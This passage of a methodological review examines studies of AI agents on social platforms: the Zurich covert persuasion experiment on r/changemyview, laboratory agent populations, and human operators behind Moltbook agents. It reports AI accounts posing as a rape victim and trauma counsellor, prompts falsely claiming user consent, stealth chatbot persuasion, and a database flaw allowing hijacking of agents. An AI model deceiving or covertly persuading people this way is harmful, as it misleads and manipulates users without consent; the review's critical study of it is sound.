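| New method, prior 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.037 | −0.061 |
| New method, prior 0.9 | 0.389 | 0.116 | −0.159 |
| Earlier version that ignores account type | 0.022 | 0.483 | −0.500 |
| Treated minus untreated accounts | −0.022 | 0.527 | −0.532 |
| The same, only accounts with Q above 0.5 | −0.028 | 0.533 | −0.560 |

The new method clearly beats the others. But a language model plays the humans, following a prompt that tells it to like success stories, so the +0.505 is not evidence about people. The simulation can only show whether the method recovers an effect that the researchers built in.

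The lack of an effect in the last row of the table can't be explained by humans and agents responding in opposite ways and cancelling out, which is part of how Overman and colleagues explain the near-zero results of the older methods. By their own figures, even the weakest prior puts only about 8% of accounts on the wrong side of 0.5, so the accounts in that comparison were almost all human. If seeing the story had raised a human account's engagement by half an action in the same round, the comparison should have shown an effect of at least 0.4, but it showed none.

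The effect must therefore have reached the human accounts another way, perhaps through other accounts' posts or through the human accounts' own earlier treatment. Earlier treatment could carry over because each account's reported mood in one round became part of its prompt in the next. In either case, a randomised experiment with nearly perfect labels would have missed an effect of half an action per round.

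This also casts doubt on what the method's coefficients mean. The equation lets humans and agents differ in their baselines and in their response to their own treatment, but not in their response to other accounts. If the story worked mostly through other accounts, the equation would still have to count the difference between humans and agents as an effect of their own treatment. It can do so because each group's treated share rises with the platform's. The method may therefore estimate the total effect about right but attribute it to the wrong cause, which would mislead a platform deciding whether to show the story to a few accounts or to everyone.

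### Is Q really a probability?

The test has another problem, which Overman and colleagues don't discuss. Their theory needs Q to be a calibrated probability, meaning that 80% of accounts with a Q of 0.8 should be human. In the simulation, they instead gave each human account a Q of 0.8 and each agent a Q of 0.2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. So few agents reach 0.8 that, with equal numbers of humans and agents, about 99.97% of accounts with a Q of 0.8 are human.

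The groups are therefore less mixed than one would infer from their Q values. With this prior, the third of accounts with the highest Q has an average Q of about 0.87, but practically all of them are human. The lowest third averages about 0.13 and contains practically no humans. The method treats the top group as 87% human and extends the line another 13 percentage points to 100%. Because the top group is already practically all human, this extension moves the estimate for humans too far from the agents' value.

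A rough calculation suggests that, if this were the only error, the method would have estimated about 0.84 with the weakest prior, 0.66 with the middle one and 0.56 with the strongest. The actual estimates were 0.605, 0.475 and 0.389. Each is only about 70% of the predicted value, so something else seems to be shrinking all three by a similar proportion. One possible cause is the problem with the coefficients described above. If the effect depends on the platform's treated share, a group's own share is only a noisy proxy for it, and this kind of noise weakens an estimated effect.

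If this is right, the middle prior did best because two errors nearly cancelled, and its mean absolute error of 0.037 is not a reliable estimate of the method's error elsewhere. Overman and colleagues instead attribute the result to a trade-off in which a weaker prior misclassifies more accounts but a sharper one leaves less variety among the groups. Rerunning the simulation with calibrated priors would help decide between the two explanations.

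On a real platform the error could easily go the other way, because a detector that does worse there than on its test set may give overconfident scores. Suppose the groups it scores as 5% and 95% human are really 20% and 80% human. With the effects from the simulation, the method would then estimate about 0.35 for humans instead of 0.505, because the "human" group contains more agents than the scores imply, and they shift the estimate towards their own response.

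Even a perfect estimate with q set to 1 would give the outcome for an all-human group on the platform as it is, with agents still posting. To learn how people would behave without agents, researchers would need experiments that vary the human share.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with almost four million members. They were testing the comments on real people without telling them. Users of the community post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The community's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025.

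*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short draft report, describes software that randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, language models saw only the post. In the "personalization" condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, had a language model pick one through a knockout tournament, and posted that reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, so these accounts had less freedom than agents in the sense used here.

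The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped the posts that were later deleted, which left 478. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%. Human comments that replied directly to a post won one 3% of the time.

These results have never been peer reviewed. A university spokesperson told Research Live that the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Outsiders also can't repeat the main analysis. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Far Did They Go?* that it does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

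The researchers knew which comments were theirs, so they needed no detector to identify the treatment. Randomisation also makes the comparison among the three AI conditions fairly trustworthy. That comparison suggests that personal information about the poster added little, and that training on successful comments made the AI's comments less successful.

The comparison with humans, which drew the most attention, is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly leave some posts without an AI comment, so they can't tell whether posters changed their minds more often than they otherwise would have. A poster who was ready to be persuaded might have given the delta to a human an hour later. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, while the software answered whatever passed its filter.

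However, neither the exclusion of deleted posts nor careless human commenters explain the gap. Posters may have been more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them, in which case excluding deleted posts inflated the AI's success rate. But if the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI's overall rate would have been between 6% and 7%, more than twice the human rate, even if it had earned no deltas on the deleted posts. The draft also puts the average rate of the personalised comments above that of 98% of "experts", users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

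But the comments differed from human ones in more than authorship. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in the archive and found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9% of them. According to the moderators' post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If readers gave deltas because of a life story that the model had invented, part of the difference between 18% and 3% came from false claims that honest human commenters would not make.

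The researchers also couldn't verify that the other users were human. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, argue that the researchers may have been testing how well language models persuade other language models. This seems unlikely to have happened often, since a detector flagged only 3% of shorter Reddit posts as fully AI-generated a year later. But even a small number of unknown agents can matter when the baseline is so low. If 5% of the supposedly human comments came from other people's agents and won deltas 17% of the time, the true human rate would be about 2% instead of 2.7%, and the draft would have understated the AI's advantage. Agents among the posters could bias the result in either direction, depending on how freely they award deltas.

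A later experiment shows the value of a proper comparison group. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

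Kalla's result is compatible with the Zurich draft. People on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments, so they knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, even though they didn't know that some were AI. Their situation was therefore closer to the open conversation. But Kalla's result undermines any inference from r/changemyview to hidden persuasion in places where nobody has asked for an argument.

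### Consent and its consequences for measurement

The moderators' main objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The community bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not contact the moderators beforehand. The moderators say they would have refused permission. They also say that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams report that the researchers falsely told the models in their prompts that the users had given informed consent.

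The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal. But in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, says that study participants are providing a service and must know about the risks, even when those are low.

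The researchers are right that people may react differently to a comment if they know it comes from an AI. But participants can know they are in a study and agree to see altered content without knowing which content is altered. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool for such experiments. It replaces the title, text, image and comments of a Reddit post on a participant's screen and leaves the address and the rest of the page unchanged. The researcher knows exactly what each participant saw, and other Reddit users don't become unwitting subjects.

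The drawback is that other users can't react to the altered post either. A participant might see an agent's remark about cyclists and get angry, but nobody else would see the remark, and it would never move up the rankings. An experiment like this can measure how one post affects one reader, but it leaves out the replies, ranking changes and further replies through which one post by an agent could lead to 60 by people.

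## What removing human participants makes possible

If every participant is an agent, a researcher can let an interaction run from the first post through the replies and rankings to the posts that follow, without making anyone an unwitting subject. Some advantages of this setup require only the absence of people, while others also require the researcher to run the environment.

### What follows from the absence of people

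When only agents post, researchers don't need a detector to tell agents from humans. People also can't react to agents and set off further reactions. On an agent-only forum, the 60 angry posts in the cycling example would also come from agents, so they would be part of what the researcher wants to study.

Removing human participants also removes many unmeasured causes. Two people who turn angry on the same evening may have watched the same football match or quarrelled on the phone, and the forum's records would show neither. Overman and colleagues point out that people interact through many channels, online and offline, while agents interact only through the platform. A language model also has no mood that lasts from one call to the next. Its output depends on its weights (the numbers fixed in training), its input text, and chance, because the software usually picks each word at random according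 to the model's probabilities.

As long as the model stays fixed, anything that influences an agent has to reach it as input. Yesterday's argument can affect today's posts only if some trace of it is in today's input, and whatever operators and web pages contribute must also arrive as input. A complete record of an agent's inputs, which nobody could compile for a person, therefore contains everything that could have influenced its posts, apart from chance.

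### What also requires control of the environment

Outside researchers have no record of the inputs given to agents on Moltbook. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), operators write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and readers of the site see only the resulting posts. Chirper's own software assembles each agent's input, so its owner could log everything, but outsiders such as Hashemi and Macy have to work with observational data. In a laboratory population, the researcher runs the software and can save every input and output.

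Researchers who run the software in a laboratory can also decide at random which agents get a new rule, feed or description, or which agents can see each other's posts. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues had to wait for the site to change its instruction files, which it did six times during their study, and compare behaviour before and after. Anything else that changed in the same week could distort the comparison.

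A researcher can also *replay* a single decision with one input changed. Suppose an agent replies angrily to the post about road tax. The researcher gives the model the same input 100 times, then another 100 times with a neutral post in place of the road-tax post. If, say, 60 of the first 100 replies are angry and 20 of the second 100 are, the road-tax post raised the chance of an angry reply by 40 percentage points. A researcher can never see how a human participant would have responded at the same moment to a different post.

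To see what the angry reply would have led to, which replay doesn't show, the researcher has to *restart* the population from a saved state and let it run on, once with the post and once without, as Overman and colleagues did with their simulated dating forum. Chance can make two identical runs diverge, so one run of each kind is rarely enough.

| Setting | What the researcher knows | What they can randomise | What they can repeat |
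|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform with independent operators (Moltbook) | Public posts, comments and votes; the site's instruction files; usually not an agent's model, memory or private instructions | Only what their own agents do | Nothing, because the platform has a single history |
| Platform that hosts all agents (Chirper) | Descriptions, posts, follows and the menu of actions; the owner could also log every input | Outsiders: nothing beyond the agents they create. The owner: feeds, rules and models | Outsiders: nothing. The owner: decisions and populations, if it saves their states |
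| Laboratory population | Model, prompts, everything each agent read and wrote | Descriptions, feeds, networks, rules and models | Single decisions and whole populations, while the same model remains available |

Most of the entries that matter for causal questions are in the bottom row. A researcher who can only watch an agent-only platform still gets only observational data, even though no humans post there.

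### A naming game with committed minorities

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can settle on a shared convention when nobody tells them to. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five games. Its prompt didn't mention a wider population, so it had no reason to seek general agreement.

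The agents still reached general agreement in runs with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but the Llama 2 populations had settled on one letter by round 15. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, at about the same speed. Some letters won far more often than others. The order in which the agents saw the letters doesn't explain this, because the software shuffled the list every time.

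The researchers looked for the source of this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. They then used a form of replay, giving the model different memories and recording its choices. After two failed matches in which it had played M and then Q, the model returned to M 84.8% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the likely memories after two games, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%, and further games increased this advantage.

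Ashery and colleagues describe a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. But a single agent also shows the bias once it has a history, so a researcher can find it by giving one agent the right memory. Testing an agent with an empty memory misses it.

Ashery and colleagues tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They loaded every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The necessary share of committed agents ranged from 2% in a Llama 3 population (one agent out of 48) to 67% in a Llama 2 population. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents at all. An experiment with people, which they cite, supports a threshold of about 25%.

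The range of thresholds, from 2% to 67%, probably overstates how much the models differ. The Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, so they lost evidence of the old convention sooner, and the researchers used a different time limit for them. But the threshold also depended on which letter the population started with, and researchers can separate that effect from the effect of the minority's size only if they can set the starting state.

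### Song recommendations in parallel worlds

The effect of popularity counts is hard to study on a real platform because good posts attract votes and votes attract readers. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts addressed this with the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets, or "worlds". In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 168,480 agents.

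They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no sound. An agent read all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each of 13 models there were 17 worlds:

- In one independent world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw anyone else's recommendations.
- In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, every title came with its number of recommendations so far, in random order.
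- In eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents each, the titles were also in order of popularity, and the prompt said so.

All the counts began at zero. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds of the same kind, across all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. This measurement requires more than one world, however many agents each contains, because a single run shows which song won but not whether another would have won on a second run.

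Unpredictability was close to zero for every model when agents couldn't see the counts, and it rose significantly for all 13 when they could. Because the worlds had the same songs, model and procedure, the difference must come from chance early choices that later agents copied. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the strong-influence worlds predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the independent world did. Unpredictability was nearly twice as high for the eight models without built-in reasoning as for the five reasoning models.

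To compare these results with those for people, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far recommendations in each influence world departed from those in the independent world, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / p₀(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share in the influence world and p₀(i) its share in the independent world. D is zero when the shares are identical. On average, D was about nine times as high for agents as for people under weak influence and four times as high under strong influence. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices moved closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment, while choices in the agents' worlds showed no consistent movement.

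The comparison among agents is much more reliable than the one between agents and people. People in the Music Lab listened to songs, decided how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas agents read lyrics, always tried four and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

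### Separating the number of accounts from reach

Four accounts pushing the same argument may persuade more people than one account, but on a real platform they usually also reach more people. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated the number of accounts from their reach. They preregistered an experiment with 448 populations of 12 agents discussing policies for online platforms, such as labels for AI content. The agents posted, voted and updated their positions over six rounds.

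A single hostile account pushed one side of the argument in some populations, and four accounts with the same instructions did so in others. In both cases, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary posts in each of the last five rounds, for a total of 60 hostile views per population. Agents recorded their positions on a scale from −3 to +3. With four smaller models, four accounts moved positions 0.057 points further in the intended direction than one did (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, the estimated difference was −0.040 points. Four accounts therefore had no reliable advantage over one when reach was equal, and any average advantage among the smaller models was probably small.

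Other populations saw either no posts by other agents or a feed of posts ranked by likes. The feed made the agents' wording slightly more similar, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But random assignment identifies only the effect of the treatment as a whole, and the experiment had no unranked feed, so it can't separate the effect of reading other agents' posts from the effect of ranking them.

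Posts can also be hard to interpret, even with complete logs. In an exploratory study of misinformation, Usman and Williamson used two language models to label whether agents had endorsed or rejected a false claim. The models' labels matched in only 43.6% of cases, and the two sets of labels gave different directions for the treatment's effect.

### Why the sample size is the number of populations

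When agents interact, the unit of analysis is the whole population. Hashemi and colleagues had 5,760 agents in each influence condition for each model, but only eight worlds. Agents within a world responded to the same early choices, so another agent added much less information than another world would have.

Suppose a researcher runs 40 separate populations of 50 agents and gives a new ranking rule to 20 of them. The outcome is an agreeableness score from 0 to 1. Treating whole populations keeps influence between treated and untreated agents out of the comparison. If the populations' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is

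√(0.10²/20 + 0.10²/20) ≈ 0.032

A researcher who treated all 2,000 agents as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between agents, would instead calculate

√(0.30²/1,000 + 0.30²/1,000) ≈ 0.013

An observed difference of 0.04 would then appear to be three standard errors from zero, which looks like strong evidence. Calculated correctly, it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the rule had no effect, the incorrect calculation would give a significant result about 41% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

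The dependence behind this error is fairly weak. The *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation between agents that comes from differences between populations, is about 0.093. With 50 agents per population, the variance of a population's average is about 5.6 times what it would be if the agents were independent (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.093). This multiplier, the design effect, grows with population size. Doubling each population to 100 agents would therefore reduce the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.030, assuming the same intraclass correlation, while doubling the number of populations would reduce it to 0.022.

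The researcher could also reduce the standard error by creating 20 starting states and restarting from each one, so that it runs once with the rule and once without. If the two runs from the same state had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would again be 0.022, using only the original 40 runs. If chance events during the run mattered much more than the starting state, pairing would barely reduce the standard error.

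Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated the dependence in an experiment. They created groups of eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, which differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. In some groups the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't talk. Each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In the first of two scenarios, the scores of the agents that had talked changed by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 for the silent ones.

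The researchers tested this difference by group rather than by agent. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 groups into eight and five. The actual division into eight talking and five silent groups gave the most extreme result of these, so the p-value was 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three groups on each side, there are only 20 divisions, and a two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 0.10, no matter how many agents each group contains.

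They also replayed the questionnaire from the saved states at temperature zero, where the model picks its most probable answer. The silent agents gave the same answers both times because their input had not changed, so their earlier change of 0.76 points was random noise. The answers of the agents that had talked still changed by 1.23 points.

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate, but the change in scores is not good evidence for this, since eight agents could all change independently. Three quarters of the extra change also appeared in agents that wrote alone for the 30 rounds, and the remaining quarter was not statistically significant. The intraclass correlation is more relevant, and their estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. The lowest estimate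 shows no sign of dependence, but estimates from so few groups are too imprecise to justify counting agents instead of populations.

A controlled experiment can also introduce a confound by accident. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek, they ran the talking and silent groups under different model names and did not record the exact versions. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the model instead of the conversation.

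### Is a controlled population only a simulation?

This control may reduce realism, because a laboratory population only simulates a society. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 agents as stand-ins for people. They gave the agents invented profiles and feeds of real tweets, and randomly varied how the feeds presented news. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised the predicted number of reactions to news from 0.03 to 0.23 per step. Moving those two posts to the top raised it to 1.62. The agents apparently did not read each other's posts, so it is reasonable here to count each agent as a separate observation.

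If the question is about people, these results need to be checked against human data. The researchers compared the effect of adding news with the effect in an earlier field experiment, and found that the two had the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added. They had no such comparison for moving news to the top, which produced their largest effect. All their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and Hashemi and colleagues found that this model modestly favours titles near the top of a list, much less strongly than people do. Moving news to the top could therefore affect people quite differently.

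Ashery and colleagues, by contrast, say explicitly that they don't treat their agents as proxies for people. They wanted to know whether language-model agents form conventions, and they tested those agents directly, so the objection that the agents are not real people is irrelevant to their question.

A weaker form of the objection still applies, because agents on a public platform may have web access, longer memories and instructions from operators, and so may behave differently from agents that see five past games and a list of letters. Results can also become outdated as models change. Across the 13 models in the song experiment, those that scored higher on a general capability index departed less from independent taste, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. An estimate of herding from one model may therefore not hold for its successor, though researchers who have kept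 their code and prompts can rerun the experiment.

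## Human operators behind agent accounts

Outside researchers can't see the private instructions that operators give their Moltbook agents, so it is hard to check the premise that no human directs them. Evidence from the platform's first two weeks shows that people could direct or impersonate agents and that some probably did, but it is much less clear how many.

### Degrees of operator influence

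An operator may do no more than set an agent up, or may write everything that appears under its name.

| What the operator does | Who chooses the topic | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a description and leaves the agent alone | The model, guided by the description | The model |
| Suggests a topic | The operator | The model |
| Dictates a post for the agent to send | The operator | The operator |
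| Posts directly through the site's interface for programs, using the agent's key | The operator | The operator |

The premise holds only in the first row. In the last row, the account isn't an agent, because no language model takes part. Yet all four cases can produce the same public record, a post under an agent's name.

The boundary between the first two rows is blurred. An operator who writes "praise my coin in every post" into an agent's description never has to intervene again, but still decides what the agent posts about for as long as it runs. Chirper's users can do this too, although they can't dictate individual posts.

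### What the exposed database showed

At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a key in Moltbook's web pages that opened its whole database to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held login keys for 1.5 million registered agents but listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register. It also did not check whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script, so anyone could publish their own words as an agent's by sending a simple web request.

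Operators didn't have to break in to exploit that last weakness, since they already had the keys to their own agents. 404 Media reported that the exposed database also let anyone take control of other people's agents and post whatever they wanted. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* says that 404 Media examined the database independently and confirmed that the keys were accessible. Wiz's researchers also found that they could edit existing posts without logging in, and changed one to prove it.

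Moltbook fixed the last of these vulnerabilities at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Until then, a post could contain words that neither the agent nor its operator had written. The fix did not stop operators from posting by hand through their agents' accounts.

Wiz concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) quoted this as a finding that could undermine the site's mythos. The database is good evidence of fleets, but it doesn't show how closely anyone operated them, since one person can register 88 agents and never instruct them again. Most registered agents had never posted. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media estimated how many posts humans had written.

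Some of the most famous posts may have had human authors. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. The nonexistent posts misled newspaper readers, but they were never in the datasets and so can't have distorted them.

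### What studies of Moltbook assume

Li and colleagues call Moltbook an "AI-only society" of autonomous agents. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) states that every poster is an AI agent. It also states that the platform verifies agents' identity through their owners' X accounts, but that check confirms only that an account has an owner.

Price and colleagues avoid the problem by using "agent" for any account that can post, comment or vote, regardless of who or what operates it. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, defines an agent account more strictly, as one run by a language-model process "rather than direct human operation", but acknowledges that the data can't fully separate autonomous from human-guided behaviour.

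The choice matters little for a count of posts or comments, but it matters more for a claim about what agents can or can't do. Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to feedback from others, and took this as a sign of weak socialisation among them. An account whose operator had it post the same advertisement every day would also ignore feedback, but its behaviour would not be evidence of how agents respond to each other.

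### Inferring human influence from timing

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which analysed about 47,000 early posts, called attribution on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous". *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, tries to resolve this ambiguity using timestamps. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent regularly, and Li reports that Moltbook's instructions asked for at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, which would become uneven if a person prompted it whenever something came to mind.

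Li measures this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient of variation is 0.25. Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and values in between as ambiguous.

The first version of the paper, dated 7 February 2026, covered ten days. A revised version covers fourteen days and 55,932 authors, of whom 9,838 had the five posts Li required for classification. Of these, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5 and 54.8% had one above 1.0. Li concludes that people drove most of the behaviour that had made Moltbook famous.

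As Li acknowledges, nobody has a set of Moltbook accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed to test this method against, so its error rate has not been measured. The method also leaves out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times, and they may differ from the rest.

In the first version, Li argued that other evidence also linked irregular timing to human influence. A language model had scored posts for supposed signs of that influence, such as promotion or a reference to a completed task, and accounts with irregular timing scored higher on average. Their owners were also more likely to have no followers on X. In the revised version, these relationships almost disappear. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, is 0.04 for both content and ownership. Li now says that timing, content and ownership capture separate dimensions of behaviour. This may be true, but then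 content and ownership no longer support the claim that irregular timing reveals a human.

Regular timing is weak evidence of autonomy because it shows only that posting is automated. Someone who schedules a program to publish handwritten advertisements every four hours would have a coefficient of zero. Although Li argues that an operator would need sustained effort to keep up such a rhythm, a scheduler makes it easy.

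An agent can post irregularly without any human intervention. The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, and the agent then decides whether to post. If it posts after a random quarter of its checks, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post after more than three quarters of them. Li's method is therefore more likely to classify agents as autonomous if they post after most of their checks. Moltbook also changed the heartbeat interval on 5 February, so an agent that followed its instructions could have become irregular for that reason alone.

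Eziz looked for a four-hour rhythm in a separate archive by placing 220,461 comments on a four-hour clock. The concentration was 0.03, where 0 means no concentration and 1 means every comment falls at the same point. But agents that joined at different times would wake at different times, so their individual heartbeats could cancel out in the total. Eziz didn't test individual agents, so the result is compatible with Li's assumption that agents have regular cycles.

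### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Without the content and ownership evidence, Li relies mainly on evidence from a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset the agents' login keys, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first version of the paper, 87.7% of agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as independent confirmation that irregular agents had humans behind them.

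The confirmation isn't independent, because the shutdown itself can make an agent's timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except when the site is down, and has 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. The mean gap is 5.9 hours and the standard deviation is 8.5 hours. The coefficient of variation is therefore 1.44, so Li would count the agent as human-influenced even though it posts on a regular schedule whenever the site is up.

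More generally, an agent with *n* gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has this coefficient:

10√n / (n + 11)

It is above 1 for every *n* from 2 to 76. Fourteen days can contain at most 73 four-hour gaps besides the shutdown. Any agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after a 44-hour shutdown would therefore be classified as human-influenced, if it had enough posts to classify. In the methods, Li mentions removing gaps shorter than one second but describes no step that removes the shutdown.

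This could explain much of the difference between 87.7% and 36.9%. Agents that returned after the restart have the long gap in their records, whereas those that posted only before or only after the shutdown don't. A better test would calculate each agent's coefficient from its posts before the shutdown and then check which agents returned first. The shutdown can't explain all the irregularity, because only 9.2% of authors had regular timing in one of Li's time windows from before it.

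In the revised analysis by time window, the share of regular authors is highest after the restart, at 47.9%. Li attributes increases in this share to newly registered agents, whose records would have no shutdown gap. Even if irregular agents did return first, that would be hard to interpret, because a human had to reconnect every existing agent. The order of return may mostly reflect how closely operators were watching, and an attentive operator doesn't necessarily tell an agent what to post.

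The dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li's methods section puts it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is about 68 hours rather than 44, but the introduction says the platform went offline on 1 February. A start at 17:35 on that day would give 44 hours, so the date in the methods is probably a mistake. It may have affected the results, since Li reports using the 31 January time to separate posts from before and after the breach.

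Neither set of dates fits the other records well. Eziz's archive has a continuous 63.5-hour run of comments that begins at 04:20 UTC on 2 February, well before the supposed restart. Price and colleagues quote a post from 2 February that had received 12 comments, and Li's data include 101 comments that four very active accounts made that day. So Moltbook can't have been completely offline for the whole period, unless several sets of timestamps are wrong. A shorter outage would distort the coefficients less, but then Li's "first six hours after the restart" may not have followed a restart.

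### Tracing viral themes

Li also tried to trace six themes that had attracted attention: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and talk of "my human". For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment that contained one, and looked at the timing of the account that wrote it. In the first version of the paper, the accounts with the earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had coefficients above 1.0. The account with the first anti-human post had a coefficient of 0.88, and the other two accounts had posted too little to classify.

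Li emphasises that none of these themes came from a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six authors could be classified, and 26.5% of all classified authors in that version had regular timing. If four of them were picked at random, the chance that none was regular would be 29%, and the chance that at least three were irregular, as in Li's results, would be about 14%. All four had also posted before the shutdown, so if they continued afterwards, the long gap would have raised their coefficients.

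A keyword search may not find the origin of an idea either. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Even if a person dictated that post, people may not have prompted the thousands of later posts about consciousness. Li sees the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post as a sign that a person wrote it, but language models can write absurd humour too, and the operator's claim to have been asleep at the time remains untested.

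Li also cites a fall in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.14% after the restart, and interprets it as content disappearing once people had to reconnect their agents. However, the share of posts about "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, and Li attributes that theme to topic suggestions in Moltbook's instructions. A decline alone therefore doesn't show which explanation applies to a theme, and public interest in the site may have changed at the same time.

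The paper's estimate of how quickly human influence fades is weaker still. Li reports a half-life of 0.65 reply levels, based on features of the text such as its length. But replies were shorter than opening posts whoever started the thread. Average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 two levels down in threads started by supposedly human-influenced authors, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by supposedly autonomous ones.

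Li acknowledges several other limits. Li used one language model to label all the content and did not check its reliability. Operators could imitate the heartbeat, and the method can't distinguish manipulation from harmless testing or artistic performance. In an author's note, Li reports working under extreme time pressure and relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that the paper may contain errors.

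### Comment farming and clusters of agents

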